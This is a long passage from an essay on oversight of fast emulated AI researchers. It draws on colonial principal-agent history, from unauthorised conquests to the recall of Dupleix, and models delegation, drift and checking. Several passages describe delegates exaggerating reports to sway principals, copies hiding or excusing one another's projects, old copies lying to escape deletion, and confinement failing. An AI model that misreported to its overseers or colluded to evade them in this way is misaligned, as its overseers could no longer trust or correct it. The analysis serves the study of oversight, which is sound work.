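Andrew Jackson is a rare case of one man who held both positions. As a general in 1818, he seized Spanish Florida without authority. As president in 1836 and 1837, he passed up a chance to acquire the newly independent republic of Texas, despite public pressure to take it, because it would probably have meant war with Mexico. Anderson pairs the two cases partly because the same man made both decisions. The change fits Anderson's theory, but Jackson was also nearly twenty years older, and Texas carried more risk than Florida. As president, he would also have taken the blame for a war that could have won him fame as a general, so his personal interests had changed with his job.

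Anderson acknowledges that profit and glory also motivated some agents. His main example of an economic motive is Adolph Lüderitz, a German trader who annexed land without his government's authorisation in what became South-West Africa (now Namibia), Germany's first overseas colony. Other agents wanted promotion or the prestige of conquest, and some felt threatened by people across the border. Anderson does not rank these motives, and says their strength varied widely between places and periods.

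Some of the most ambitious men in Anderson's study were hardly agents. In his notes, he describes a few cases, including the German annexations in East Africa, in which private citizens acted without government support. He regards these more as people usurping state authority than as failures of delegation. We can learn little from them about how far a delegate will stray from instructions it has accepted.

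Anderson gives good reasons to doubt that the drift behind conquests was mostly self-interest, though he has not measured how much of it was sincere. Sincerity and self-interest are hard to separate, because an officer whose career would benefit from a war could easily persuade himself that the war was necessary. Private profit explains much more in the trading companies, where a clerk who kept the good cloth for himself probably didn't believe he was doing what was best for the East India Company.

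An emulated researcher would share the frontier officer's narrow responsibility, since it might spend decades on one problem while its principal also had to think about money, the law and everyone the work might affect. But the difference in urgency could be reversed. To a delegate at *k* = 1,000, a danger one year away on the clock is a thousand subjective years away. The delegate might see no harm in another decade of study, but that would take almost four days of clock time, which its principal might not have to spare. Their different positions would still cause disagreements, but these might not be the ones colonial governments had with their officers.

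### Why capitals kept what they had not ordered

An agent who seized territory needed his government to agree to keep it. Anderson's second question is why governments so often agreed, even when they would never have ordered the seizure.

Governments kept conquests they hadn't ordered partly because their agents had already incurred much of the cost. Suppose a province is worth 10 to a government, conquering it costs 8 and governing it costs 5. A sensible government won't order the conquest, because it would spend 13 to gain 10. But if an officer conquers the province anyway, the 8 is gone, and the government should keep the province because it can now spend 5 to gain 10. The numbers are invented, but a fait accompli can work this way even on a perfectly rational principal. Anderson adds that leaders also disliked wasting the money and lives their agents had spent.

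Domestic politics had the same effect. Newspapers, opposition politicians and the public tended to side with their countrymen, whoever had started the trouble. Agents took advantage of this. In 1890, when Cecil Rhodes set out to acquire what became Rhodesia, he recruited young men from influential families so that the British government would be under more pressure to rescue the expedition if it failed.

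Leaders also worried about honour. A government might not care about a distant province, but could still fear that giving it up would look weak to its other subjects and to rival powers. Publicly punishing the agent would mean admitting it had lost control of him. It was often less embarrassing to accept the territory and hide that nobody had ordered its capture.

Anderson suggests that something similar may have happened in 2014, when Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, crossed into eastern Ukraine with 52 volunteers and helped start the war in the Donbas. Some writers believe he defied Moscow's orders. Russian leaders seemed reluctant to get involved at first, but then felt bound to support him. Much about the episode remains uncertain, including how much the leaders knew beforehand.

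Governments were most likely to refuse territory when keeping it risked economic isolation, a war with a regional power or a clash with another great power. Italy gave up the port of Fiume, which the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio had seized in 1919, because it feared the reaction of France, Britain and above all the United States. Russia occupied the Ili region for nearly ten years but returned it in 1881 to avoid a war with China.

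Great powers did accept such risks in conquests they had planned themselves. Anderson argues that this is because leaders who plan a conquest can choose the time and place and prepare for the consequences, whereas an unauthorised conquest gives them no chance to prepare.

His theory assumes that leaders usually judge these risks correctly, but they sometimes misjudged them. In 1874, fearing how Britain and Germany would react, France gave back Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, which an officer had seized without orders. Less than a decade later, another officer seized Tonkin. This time leaders in Paris played down the risk that China would intervene, kept the territory, and ended up at war with China.

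### One acceptance and one refusal

Nevelskoi's annexation of the Amur basin shows that a loyal agent can be right about the facts and still override a decision that was not his to make. The Presidential Library's *Birthday anniversary of Admiral Gennady I. Nevelskoy*, a commemorative article from a Russian state institution, gives the background. Russian officials had long believed that ships could not enter the Amur and that Sakhalin was a peninsula. In 1849 Nevelskoi, a naval officer delivering cargo to Kamchatka, explored the area without waiting for the tsar's permission. He found that Sakhalin was an island and that ships could enter the river.

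An imperial order then forbade him to go down the Amur again, because this might damage relations with China and Japan. In August 1850 he went back anyway and founded a military post near the river's mouth. According to the Presidential Library's *Nikolayevsky Post on Amur founded*, he raised the Russian flag and told the local people that Sakhalin and the whole Amur region as far as Korea belonged to Russia.

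A government committee called Nevelskoi's conduct arbitrary and proposed reducing him to the rank of common sailor. According to Mark's Russian Military History, a personal website, many senior officials feared conflict with China and Britain, but Nikolai Muravyov, the governor of Eastern Siberia, supported him. Tsar Nicholas I overruled the committee, saying that where the Russian flag had once been raised, it must not be lowered. Nevelskoi returned to the Far East the next year and eventually became an admiral. China ceded the region in treaties of 1858 and 1860.

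Sunk costs can hardly explain the tsar's decision. Nearly four years after its founding, the post had only five houses, a warehouse, a yard and a bell tower, so Russia would have lost very little by abandoning it in 1850. The tsar's remark was about honour. The case is also hard to reconcile with Anderson's rule that governments refused when the risk was high, because many of the tsar's officials thought this risk was high. Perhaps the tsar judged the danger differently, or perhaps Muravyov's support for Nevelskoi mattered more to him.

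Nevelskoi knew more about the river than the government in St Petersburg did, and anyone who doubted him could have sent another ship to check. But the order he disobeyed concerned diplomacy with China and Japan, and he had learned nothing about that from his discovery. His knowledge of the river may have made him too confident about the diplomacy.

In southern Africa, the British government refused a similar gift. In May 1835, during a war with the Xhosa, the colonial government at the Cape annexed about 7,000 square miles of Xhosa land, according to *Colonial Discourse and the Colonisation of Queen Adelaide Province, South Africa* (1998). The governor, Sir Benjamin D'Urban, named the new province after the British queen. His troops had destroyed villages, crops and food stores. In December the colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, rejected the annexation, and officials at the Cape later gave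 the land back. (Anderson calls the area the Transkei, "across the Kei", although the province lay on the colony's side of the Kei River.)

Anderson attributes this refusal to the territory's seeming worthless and to the British public's disgust at the treatment of the people who lived there. He does not cite any danger of war with a great power. Domestic pressure, which usually helped the agent, worked against him. Concern for honour did not lead Britain to keep the province either, despite its royal name.

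Glenelg also had information from people other than D'Urban. *The Glenelg-D'Urban Dispute* describes unsigned letters that sharply criticized the governor's frontier policy and survive as copies in the British archives. Glenelg referred to them in the despatch of 26 December 1835, and the article concludes that they had an important effect on events. Nevelskoi, by contrast, was supported by the most powerful official in the region. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a government that hears only from the agent and his friends will find it harder to refuse him.

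### When it pays to delegate

A simple model from economics and political science captures the choice between an ignorant principal and a delegate who judges differently. Suppose the best decision is a point on a line, such as the right number of months to spend on a line of research. The principal doesn't know where the point lies. She knows only its average position and its variance, σ², which measures how uncertain she is. The delegate knows the exact point but prefers one that is a distance *b* away. This bias could come from greed, but it could equally come from a sincere difference of opinion. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the best point:

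- If she decides alone, she does best to choose the average, and her expected loss is σ².
- If the delegate decides, her loss is *b*².

She should therefore delegate when *b*² is less than σ². A biased expert can be better than an unbiased principal who is guessing.

The economist Bengt Holmström, who began working on this problem in the 1970s, studied a compromise in which the principal lets the delegate choose freely within limits. Wouter Dessein, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), compared handing over the decision with asking for advice. Biased advisers distort what they tell the principal, so some of their knowledge never reaches her. Dessein found that she does better by handing over the decision as long as the bias is small compared with her uncertainty.

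The model has no clock, but adding one is easy. Suppose the delegate starts with no bias and its aims then change in random steps. Its expected squared bias grows in proportion to subjective time:

expected *b*² = *D* × subjective years

The drift rate *D* is the amount added each year. Let σ² = 4 and *D* = 0.02. Nobody has measured either quantity for an emulation, and I chose these values only to make the arithmetic easy. The expected loss from delegating reaches 4 after 200 subjective years, or 73 days of clock time at *k* = 1,000. After that, the principal would do better to make the next decision herself, even though she knows much less.

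As with the isolated crews, the break-even time depends heavily on how aims change. If aims drifted steadily in one direction, with the same squared bias of 0.02 in the first year, break-even would come after about 14 subjective years, or five days of clock time. With a strong enough pull back towards the original aims, it would never come.

This makes speed look dangerous, but the calculation assumes that the delegate's knowledge advantage stays at 4 while its bias grows. That is an odd way to describe a researcher, whose whole purpose is to learn. Suppose instead that it starts with no advantage and learns at a steady rate *G*. After *t* subjective years, the principal loses an extra *G* × *t* by deciding without it, and *D* × *t* by letting it decide. Delegation pays when:

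*D* × *t* < *G* × *t*, which means *D* < *G*

Time and the speed factor both cancel out. At any speed, she should delegate if the delegate learns faster than it drifts, and should not if it drifts faster than it learns. Higher speed only makes the gain or loss larger. With *G* = 0.03 and *D* = 0.02, 73 days at *k* = 1,000 produce a net gain of 2 on each decision, compared with 0.002 at ordinary speed. Swapping the two rates would turn these gains into losses of the same size.

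Most research problems don't yield new knowledge at a steady rate forever. Suppose the delegate learns at a rate of 0.04 a year until it has gained an advantage of 4, after which it has nothing left to learn. It reaches that limit after 100 subjective years, when its expected squared bias is only 2, and this is the best time to use its conclusions. Over the next 100 years its expected squared bias also rises to 4, and the benefit of delegating disappears. At *k* = 1,000, the best time comes after about 37 days and the benefit is gone after 73. The principal should therefore worry less about how long the delegate has been running than about whether it is still learning anything useful.

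The principal can't measure *D* or *G* directly. The model also assumes that one unknown quantity affects every option equally, so that a delegate who has learned it can hit any target exactly. In *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004), the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz showed how many standard results depend on that assumption. The assumption suits research poorly, because forty years' work on one method may reveal almost nothing about another. If the principal rejects the delegate's method for another, most of what the delegate has learned may be useless to her.

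### Learning or drift

Suppose an emulated researcher spends forty subjective years on a question and concludes that its instructions are mistaken. It may have discovered something that would also have persuaded its principal if she had thought about the question for as long. Or it may have come to care about something she doesn't. It could be equally sincere and write an equally good report in either case.

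She can't reject every conclusion that surprises her, since she commissioned the work to learn things she didn't already believe. But if she accepts whatever the delegate concludes because it has thought for much longer than she has, she has no protection against drift.

It helps to separate claims about means from claims about ends. "Your method will not solve this problem" is a claim about means, and the principal may be able to test it without sharing the delegate's outlook. "This problem is not worth solving" may be a claim about ends, which no experiment can settle. Many disagreements mix the two. Ellenborough's defence of the conquest of Sind combined a prediction about Indian politics with a view of how much violence British rule was worth. A principal can ask her delegate to state the two kinds of claim separately, though the delegate may no longer notice the difference.

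She can also use the record to see when the delegate changed its mind. If it rejected its instructions just after an experiment failed, the failure may explain the change. If it had been complaining about its instructions for ten years before it found an argument against them, she should be more suspicious. Neither pattern is conclusive, because people often sense that something is wrong before they can explain why, and a mind that has drifted can find a real experiment convincing for bad reasons.

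When she can't separate learning from drift, she can still discount what she hears. Suppose that both the best decision and the delegate's bias follow bell curves, independently of each other, and that the delegate honestly reports the decision it thinks best. The principal should then move from her own best guess towards its recommendation by a fraction σ² ÷ (σ² + *b*²), where *b*² is the expected squared bias. Using the earlier illustrative values, with the delegate's knowledge advantage fixed at 4, her expected losses are:

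| Subjective years | Clock time at *k* = 1,000 | Delegate decides | Principal decides alone | Principal discounts an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 days | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 73 days | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 800 | 292 days | 16 | 4 | 3.2 |

After 800 subjective years, it would be a bad mistake to let the delegate decide, but its report is still worth reading.

This depends on the delegate not exaggerating to offset the discount. After 50 years, the principal should move 80% of the way towards its recommendation, so a delegate that knows this and wants her to move 10 units has a reason to recommend 12.5. If it is convinced that she is making a terrible mistake, even a well-meaning delegate may feel obliged to exaggerate, much as Frere did about the Zulu king. Once she suspects exaggeration, she will discount further, and Dessein's problem returns. The log may give her some protection,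 since a delegate that exaggerates in its reports has to keep its private working consistent with them.

### Reports are harder to impose than conquests

D'Urban could send soldiers into Xhosa territory and Nevelskoi could raise a flag, and by the time their governments could respond, the situation had changed. A researcher that can only send reports has no such power. If its principal rejects a recommendation, she has lost some computing time, but the outside world is unchanged.

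This weakens most of the pressures that made colonial governments give in. A report can't put young men from influential families in danger, and if the principal controls what leaves the computer, the delegate can't start a newspaper campaign. The principal can also set the report aside and return to it next month, whereas a government that abandoned a province might have needed another war to get it back.

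The difference is smaller than it looks in three situations. The first is when the report contains something people will use before they understand it. If the delegate sends a large computer program and the principal runs it unchecked, the delegate has acted through her. The second is when the information itself is dangerous. A principal who has read a simple recipe for a weapon can't unlearn it, and her staff may have read it too. The third is when the confinement fails, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

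In the first situation, the principal can still refuse, but she may find it hard. She might have spent a large sum on computing, told investors to expect results and promised the public a breakthrough. Her engineers may want to use the program because it works. These pressures resemble sunk costs, domestic politics and honour, although the delegate has only submitted its work.

### Rivals who might say yes

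Competition between developers could add to those pressures. Anderson's great powers mostly gave up territory because they feared how rivals would react if they kept it. An AI developer is more likely to fear falling behind if it rejects a useful result. The Amur is a closer parallel here than Fiume. According to the Presidential Library, the Russian government had begun paying attention to the region partly because it feared that Britain, France or the United States might seize the river's mouth first.

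Suppose checking a report takes *w* weeks and each week of delay costs the developer *L* in lost advantage. The result is dangerously flawed with probability *p*, the check would find the flaw with probability *q*, and using the flawed result would cost *H*. The check is worth making when:

*p* × *q* × *H* > *w* × *L*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5, *H* = 100 and *L* = 1. The developer should be willing to spend up to five weeks on the check. If a close rival raises *L* to 3, it will spend less than two weeks. If three-quarters of the harm would also fall on other people and the developer ignores their share, it will spend about three days.

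Speed can make this much worse. If a rival runs researchers at *k* = 1,000, a one-week check gives each of them another 19 subjective years. The developer may therefore feel the most pressure to skip the check when its own delegate has had the most time to drift. Speed cancelled out of the comparison between learning and drift, but it matters here because the principal still checks at human speed while the rival's researchers work 1,000 times faster.

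Even so, refusing a report would usually be easier than giving up a province. The developer can keep the report and use it later, and nobody outside needs to know it exists. It can also adopt the parts it has checked. If a rival uses an unchecked result and fails, the developer will have lost very little by waiting. But the developer must decide before it knows whether the rival will fail, and if it expects to lose the race, it may accept a risk it would otherwise have refused.

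Rival developers could reduce the pressure by agreeing to check such results for a minimum period before using them. Each would then lose less by waiting, provided it could tell whether the others were waiting too. The delegate's evidence about the others would be very unreliable if the delegate wanted its principal to approve.

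## Copies in place of many different agents

The East India Company had hundreds of posts to fill, and many of the men it sent abroad soon died. Its directors could not get to know every candidate, so they relied on nominations and bonds and accepted that some choices would turn out badly. The differences between the men gave the directors some protection, because a thief's colleagues did not all want a share of the theft, and some wanted his job. The principal of a sped-up mind can choose her delegate much more carefully, but she loses that protection if she fills every post with copies of that delegate.

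### Rivals, councils and newcomers

In the spring of 1631 the Company was seizing private goods from its own ships. According to British History Online's *East Indies*, a published summary of state papers, the directors also heard a report that May on a quarrel between two of their servants, Wylde and Boothby. They disliked the bitterness on both sides and the violence of Wylde's conduct. British History Online also summarises a letter from about June, in which George Page told the Company about his private trade in India. On the Company's orders, he had gone through his papers and listed all of it ship by ship, including trade he had done with Wylde, so the directors had this information from a man who took part in the trade.

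Rivals also informed on each other without prompting. *Some Anglo-Indian Worthies of the Seventeenth Century* (1916) describes a dispute in Bengal in 1676 between John Smith and a colleague named Clavell. Smith had brought charges against Clavell, who answered on 1 September with seventeen accusations against Smith. The local council waited for Streynsham Master, a supervisor whom the Company had just appointed with wide powers. According to the book, Master made the council settle Smith's charges first. After long debate it acquitted Clavell of unfaithfulness to the Company, and the next day it began examining the evidence against Smith. Each man had good reason to look for faults in the other, so Master received detailed accounts of both men's conduct but had equally good reason to doubt them.

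Councillors could act against their own president. The Madras Record Office's *Diary and Consultation Book of 1689* (1916) begins with a January meeting at which Elihu Yale, the president at Madras, sat with six councillors. The secretary sent London a copy of such records each year, so a councillor who disagreed with the president could record an objection that the directors would eventually read. Bodleian Libraries' catalogue entry *Abstract of the charges exhibited by the council of the factory* records charges that Yale's council later brought against him, dated October 1690 and May 1691. Nathaniel Higginson, whose name follows Yale's in the list for January 1689, became president himself in 1692. Councillors could gain from their president's disgrace, so they had reason to watch him closely but were not impartial.

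These quarrels could also stop work. *A Calendar of The Court Minutes* records that disputes between the agent and council at Bantam, in Java, had suspended trade there by 1677 or 1678. In 1776 the council at Madras arrested its governor, Lord Pigot, who died in custody the next year. *Indian Antiquary Vol 58* mentions the case in a note.

The directors also benefited when men at a post died or left, because this broke up whatever understanding the men there had reached. A newcomer owed his predecessor nothing and could blame him for any missing stock. He might pick up the local habits within a few years, but until then London had someone at the post who still found them strange.

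### One person, many times

Suppose that one candidate in twenty would cheat. A company that appoints 500 clerks will get about 25 cheats, and it is almost certain to get some but not hundreds. A principal who makes 500 copies of one candidate also gets 25 cheats on average. But assuming that copies in similar posts behave alike, she has a 95% chance of getting none and a 5% chance of getting 500, depending on which candidate she chose to copy.

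The principal can afford to choose the candidate carefully. A $10 million examination would be absurd for a single clerk, but spread over a thousand copies it comes to $10,000 each. Once she has scanned the candidate, she can also run the tests on copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. The principal can repeat a staged temptation with slight changes, each time using a fresh copy that doesn't remember the earlier tests.

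A market might not select for loyalty at all. In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said that most emulations would descend from the few hundred humans who were most productive in their world. *The Age of Em* predicts that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans" (a clan is all the copies of one original person). Hanson expects such people to be unusually conscientious and agreeable, which would help a principal. But they would also be about as exceptional as today's billionaires and heads of state, and people like that may not follow instructions they disagree with.

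The pool of candidates may be small in any case. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, and readers of the 2023 dialogue on davidad's proposal disagreed about who would volunteer for that. One sceptic expected few volunteers, most of them deeply atypical and some dangerous fanatics. Another reader answered that astronauts accept great risks. The sceptic rejected the comparison because an astronaut who survives goes home, whereas a volunteer for scanning faces certain physical death and may wake with a degraded mind in a barren environment. The project would also need people capable of the research, which narrows the choice further. The other reader pointed to wars and expeditions in which people had accepted death rates of 50% or more, and argued that sane people sometimes care about things greater than their own survival.

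The astronaut comparison shows that someone can be courageous without being a fanatic, but not what such a person would do with power. Someone who would die for a cause may be more likely than most to disobey a principal who seems to be betraying it. Another suggestion was recruiting people who were already dying. One reader said he would probably volunteer if he had terminal cancer and a few weeks left. That would enlarge the pool but leave no time for the months of observation that make careful selection worthwhile, so nearly all the testing would have to happen after the scan.

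### A hundred advisers with one opinion

Advisers who make different mistakes can correct one another. Suppose *n* advisers estimate the same quantity and the principal takes the average. Let σ² now stand for the variance of one adviser's error, and let ρ be the correlation between any two advisers' errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The variance of the average has *n* terms of σ², one for each adviser, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair, all divided by *n*². This simplifies to:

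variance of the average error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

As *n* grows, the second term approaches zero and the first does not change. The table shows how much of a single adviser's error variance remains.

| Number of advisers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 55% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 51% | 90% |

If the correlation ρ between copies' errors is 0.9, a principal gains almost nothing by consulting a hundred copies instead of one. Even an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or about 1.1, independent advisers.

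Nobody can measure ρ for emulations, but people who answer the same question twice provide a rough substitute. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed about 1.2 million guesses from contests at a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a large plastic champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000, and many guessed repeatedly. Averaging one player's guesses improved accuracy, but even an unlimited number of them would have been only about as accurate as the average of single guesses from one and a half to two different players, depending on the sample and method.

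Their explanation fits the formula. They divided a player's error into a part shared by all players, a personal bias and random noise. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, and the variance of personal bias was about twice that of the noise. Setting aside the shared errors, two guesses by one player had an error correlation of about two-thirds, so averaging endless guesses from one player reduces error only as much as averaging single guesses from one and a half people. A principal who fills every post with copies of one researcher gets the same personal bias in each.

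The same contests give some reason to think that ρ can fall. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when the player entered them together and about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. Averaging the two reduced the squared error by 16–18% for simultaneous guesses and by about 30% for the delayed ones. The players chose their own timing and could talk to one another, so delay may not have been the only cause, and van Dolder and van den Assem mention an earlier replication that found no benefit from it. Still, if a few weeks can make one person's guesses less correlated, twenty years in a different field might reduce the correlation much further.

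A principal could therefore give her copies different training, problems and colleagues. But the experience that lowers ρ can also change their aims. She would get a more varied team, but she would need to watch each member separately.

She could instead scan more people. Suppose errors correlate at 0.9 between copies of one person and at 0.1 between different people. Averaging across a hundred copies of one person leaves 90% of the variance. Ten copies each of ten people leave 18%, and one copy each of the same ten people leaves 19%, so nearly all the benefit comes from using different people. Screening ten candidates costs ten times as much as screening one, and makes it more likely that at least one of them is a cheat. But the other nine people's copies might report him.

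### Why copies make poor auditors

The same correlation weakens auditing. If three independent auditors each have a 50% chance of spotting a fault, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If the three are copies that notice exactly the same things, the chance stays at 50%. They are also likely to overlook whatever the researcher overlooked, because they share the researcher's education and favourite theories.

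Unlike Clavell, who had a motive to look hard for Smith's faults, copies may have a motive to excuse one another's. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins, and clans to discourage arguments and competition between members. He thinks clan nepotism would be a worse problem than family nepotism is for us. In *Cooperate or Specialize* he compares copy clans to the strong family clans of farming societies, which cooperated well internally but were bad at dealing fairly with outsiders. Industrial economies had to suppress such clans so that people could change jobs and work with strangers. Similarly, he expects firms of emulations to watch for nepotism and avoid relying heavily on any one clan.

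Copies might also come into conflict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that human goals are partly about oneself. Two copies that each want to be happy, or to keep running, want different things if there is only enough computing power for one. A principal might therefore find some copies willing to inform on others, though they would have a strong reason to lie.

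A copy of the delegate is unusually well suited to helping the principal find a private project the delegate may be hiding. The principal can ask the copy how it would hide such a project if it wanted to, and then look there. The answer may be a good guide to what the delegate would do, as long as the copy doesn't want to protect the delegate.

### The delegate as it was on the day it left

A principal with a checkpoint, a stored state from which an emulation can be restarted, can run an earlier version of her agent and ask what it thinks of the agent it later became. The directors in London could not ask a merchant's eighteen-year-old self, then a clerk, the same question. Hanson thinks emulations could feasibly save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. At *k* = 1,000, that is about three copies a second on the principal's clock.

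The simplest use is to restart the delegate before it has had time to drift. This removes any change in its aims since the checkpoint, but also everything it has learned since then. Suppose the research takes five subjective years to master, and the principal restarts the delegate every six. With the illustrative drift rate used earlier, 0.02 a year, the delegate's expected squared bias never rises above 0.12. But it spends five-sixths of its time relearning the subject and never gets more than a year past mastery. Its predecessor's notes would speed up the relearning, but they might also pass on drift.

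Shulman suggests saving a new state once an emulation has learned what a task requires, and making the working copies from that. The principal then has to run the five years of training only once. But every copy inherits any drift from those years, so averaging across the copies won't remove it. The principal would have to examine the trained state at least as carefully as she examined the original candidate.

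The principal can also use a checkpoint to judge the delegate's later conclusions. If the delegate decides after forty subjective years that its instructions are mistaken, the principal can start a copy saved on the day the delegate left and ask whether the copy agrees. Finnveden and colleagues would start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and let some advise on how to brief the others. If the verdict depends on the order of the arguments, something other than their merit is probably influencing it. It is a sign of drift if a copy, given a fair summary, is sure that its older self has broken a rule it never wanted broken.

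But the younger copy may not understand the older one's decisions. Forty years of work can rest on ideas it has never encountered, and a good decision often sounds terrible in summary. Finnveden and colleagues suggest either a strict standard for what counts as a faithful summary or a very high bar for the younger copy to condemn the older one. The principal could tell the younger copy more, but once it has heard everything, the same reasoning may have led it to the same conclusions as the older copy.

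Hanson describes a device called a safe that might help. One emulation seals short-lived copies of itself and of a sceptic in a closed system, where it can reveal all its reasons, and only a yes or no comes out. The sceptic outside learns whether it would have agreed, without hearing the argument. This is useful to a principal worried about dangerous information. But a "yes" shows only that the older copy persuaded the younger one. The older copy remembers being the younger one, with the same vanities and weak points, so it is unusually well placed to win by unfair means.

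Checkpoints are most useful for measuring drift. The drift rate *D* used earlier was an invented number because nobody had any way to observe it. A principal with checkpoints could wake copies of a delegate aged 0, 10, 20 and 40 subjective years since departure, give each the same hard choices, and record how far their answers differ from the youngest copy's. How that difference grows with age would help show whether the delegate's aims change randomly, move steadily in one direction or keep returning towards the start. She would need several copies of each age to allow for passing moods, and several delegates run separately from the same start, because one delegate's random changes can easily look like steady movement.

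This would tell her how much the delegate had changed, but not whether it had learned something or drifted. It also depends on honest answers. An older copy can remember what its younger self would have said, and it has a reason to give that answer if it thinks the principal will end its run for a wrong one. Finnveden and colleagues propose testing copies in thousands of conversations, some stressful and some relaxed, while software monitors the simulated brain for signs of deception. They suspect this would give an excellent understanding of a person's goals. It would probably work better than any interview, but they acknowledge that testers can't easily reproduce situations that take years to unfold, and those situations matter most here.

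### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman considers what would happen if organisations used restarts for nearly everything. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. An employer would save an emulation at its most productive moment, when it was rested and interested in the work. It would then start a new copy from that state for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Since people work much better at some times than at others, he thinks this could increase output severalfold on quick tasks. Also, no copy would last long enough for its values to drift.

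This requires people who don't mind deletion, and Shulman thinks some already exist. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys his body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought he dies. Someone who believes he would survive might regard deletion as no worse than losing the memory of one evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death in battle. In a competitive market, even a modest productivity advantage could let groups that accept deletion displace workers who care about their own survival.

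A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of a mind saved in a trusted state. It could assign a copy to watch each resident, whether to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Two hostile governments could also send joint inspection teams into each other's territory and regularly restore the inspectors to saved states, so that none carried military secrets home. But a superorganism might be more willing to fight. It might see losing 90% of its members in a war as no worse than ordinary deletion if it could replace them afterwards.

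Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), accepting that workers doing a similar range of tasks might all be copies of one highly trained emulation, and that such copies would agree a little more easily. He doubted that this advantage would extend much further. Evolution and human organisations both achieve loyalty much more often in small groups than in large ones, and he saw no sign that shared values alone bring good coordination. He thought contracts could achieve much of this coordination more easily, particularly since an emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy.

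His most important objection is that an organisation loses much of its capacity to innovate if only brief copies of one central emulation may exist. Copies that adapted to different tasks would each learn to do their own task better, but there may be no way to merge them into one mind with all their skills. He also suspected that selecting for extreme loyalty would mean losing some other quality, such as mental agility.

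Shulman and Hanson are to some extent thinking of different jobs. An inspector can check a building in an afternoon and forget it by evening, and the job may even require forgetting, whereas a researcher is valuable because of what she has learned over years. Frequent restarts therefore suit a sped-up delegate's watchers much better than the delegate itself, although watchers who are restarted often will have trouble following what it does.

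### Holding a goal still

Finnveden and colleagues ask the same question on a far longer timescale. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. They focus mostly on newly designed AI, which they expect to arrive before emulations, but they begin with why human goals drift. The causes they list are hunger and other bodily changes, aging, social pressure, and new information or arguments. They think people change in these ways at least partly because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

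An emulation's principal could remove some of these causes. She could prevent it from going hungry, might be able to keep its simulated body at one age, and could spare it social pressure by running it alone. She can't remove new information and arguments, because its job is to find them.

Digital storage deals with a different threat, the corruption of data. A computer can keep several copies of each piece of data and use the version that most of them agree on. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, three copies give the wrong answer about 0.03% of the time, and five about 0.001%. More efficient error-correcting codes exist, and copies in distant places protect against fires and earthquakes. With these methods, an institution could preserve a checkpoint almost perfectly for as long as it had computers, whereas the founders of a trading company could leave only documents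 for their successors to interpret.

But as Finnveden and colleagues explain, error correction guarantees only that the computer stores and runs the mind correctly, so it can't stop a mind from changing its values by thinking. They would control that kind of drift with the methods already described (restarts, tests, and supervision by copies that have seen less) and with majority votes among systems with slightly different backgrounds. The votes work only to the extent that those systems drift independently. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, though they admit that they can't identify and exclude every source. As a last resort, the institution could forbid any line of thought that unsettled its members, even if that meant an end to philosophy, but a principal who wanted new research could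 hardly accept such a ban.

A perfectly stable goal may still be mistaken. Finnveden and colleagues count the permanent adoption of bad values among the catastrophes their methods could cause. The values might be cruel, or they might leave out something important and be too rigid for anyone to notice. The Royal African Company would have had good reason to want agents who never changed. If it could have restored an agent each month to the state he was in when he sailed, he would have gone on trading in enslaved people for as long as the Company wished, because each reset would have erased any doubts he had developed since the last one.

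Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the best institutions might be stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. A principal could similarly let evidence change her delegate's mind about methods but require her approval for any change in its aims. That would guard against drift, but it would not have helped with the slave trade, where the agent needed approval from the people profiting from it.

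## Recall, punishment and the power to stop

A principal who fails to prevent drift can still remove the agent. Trading companies and colonial governments did this by recalling him. News of his conduct had to reach the capital, his superiors had to decide what to do, and their order had to travel out to him. He then obeyed it or found reasons to wait, and an inquiry followed at home. He kept his post at least until the order arrived.

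### Dupleix and Hastings

Joseph François Dupleix governed Pondicherry, the French company's headquarters in India. In 1749 he began using French troops to put his own candidates on Indian thrones, which led to a war with the English company. *Dupleix and Clive* (Dodwell, 1920) describes how the news reached Paris year by year. The company welcomed the first victory, and in each of the next two years it believed Dupleix when he promised an early peace. Then it heard that some 600 Frenchmen had surrendered near Trichinopoly in 1752. Dupleix had played down English resistance in his letters, so the news ruined his reputation.

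Dupleix also helped his enemies by suggesting that the French company forward to London a long letter defending his claims. The English directors passed it to their government in January 1753 as evidence that there could be no peace while he stayed. On 27 June the French ambassador privately told the Duke of Newcastle, a British minister, that the English company could drop its demand about Dupleix. This suggests that the French government had decided, or almost decided, to remove him. The encyclopedia entry *Dupleix, Joseph François* links the recall to the French company's directors, who were worried about the cost of the war. According to Dodwell, however, the ministry made the decision without telling the directors.

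The order reached Pondicherry on 1 August 1754, 400 days after the ambassador's assurance. In the meantime Dupleix had lost more than 400 men in a night attack on Trichinopoly. He had also opened peace talks that he did not want to succeed, and had claimed the government of all India south of the river Kistna.

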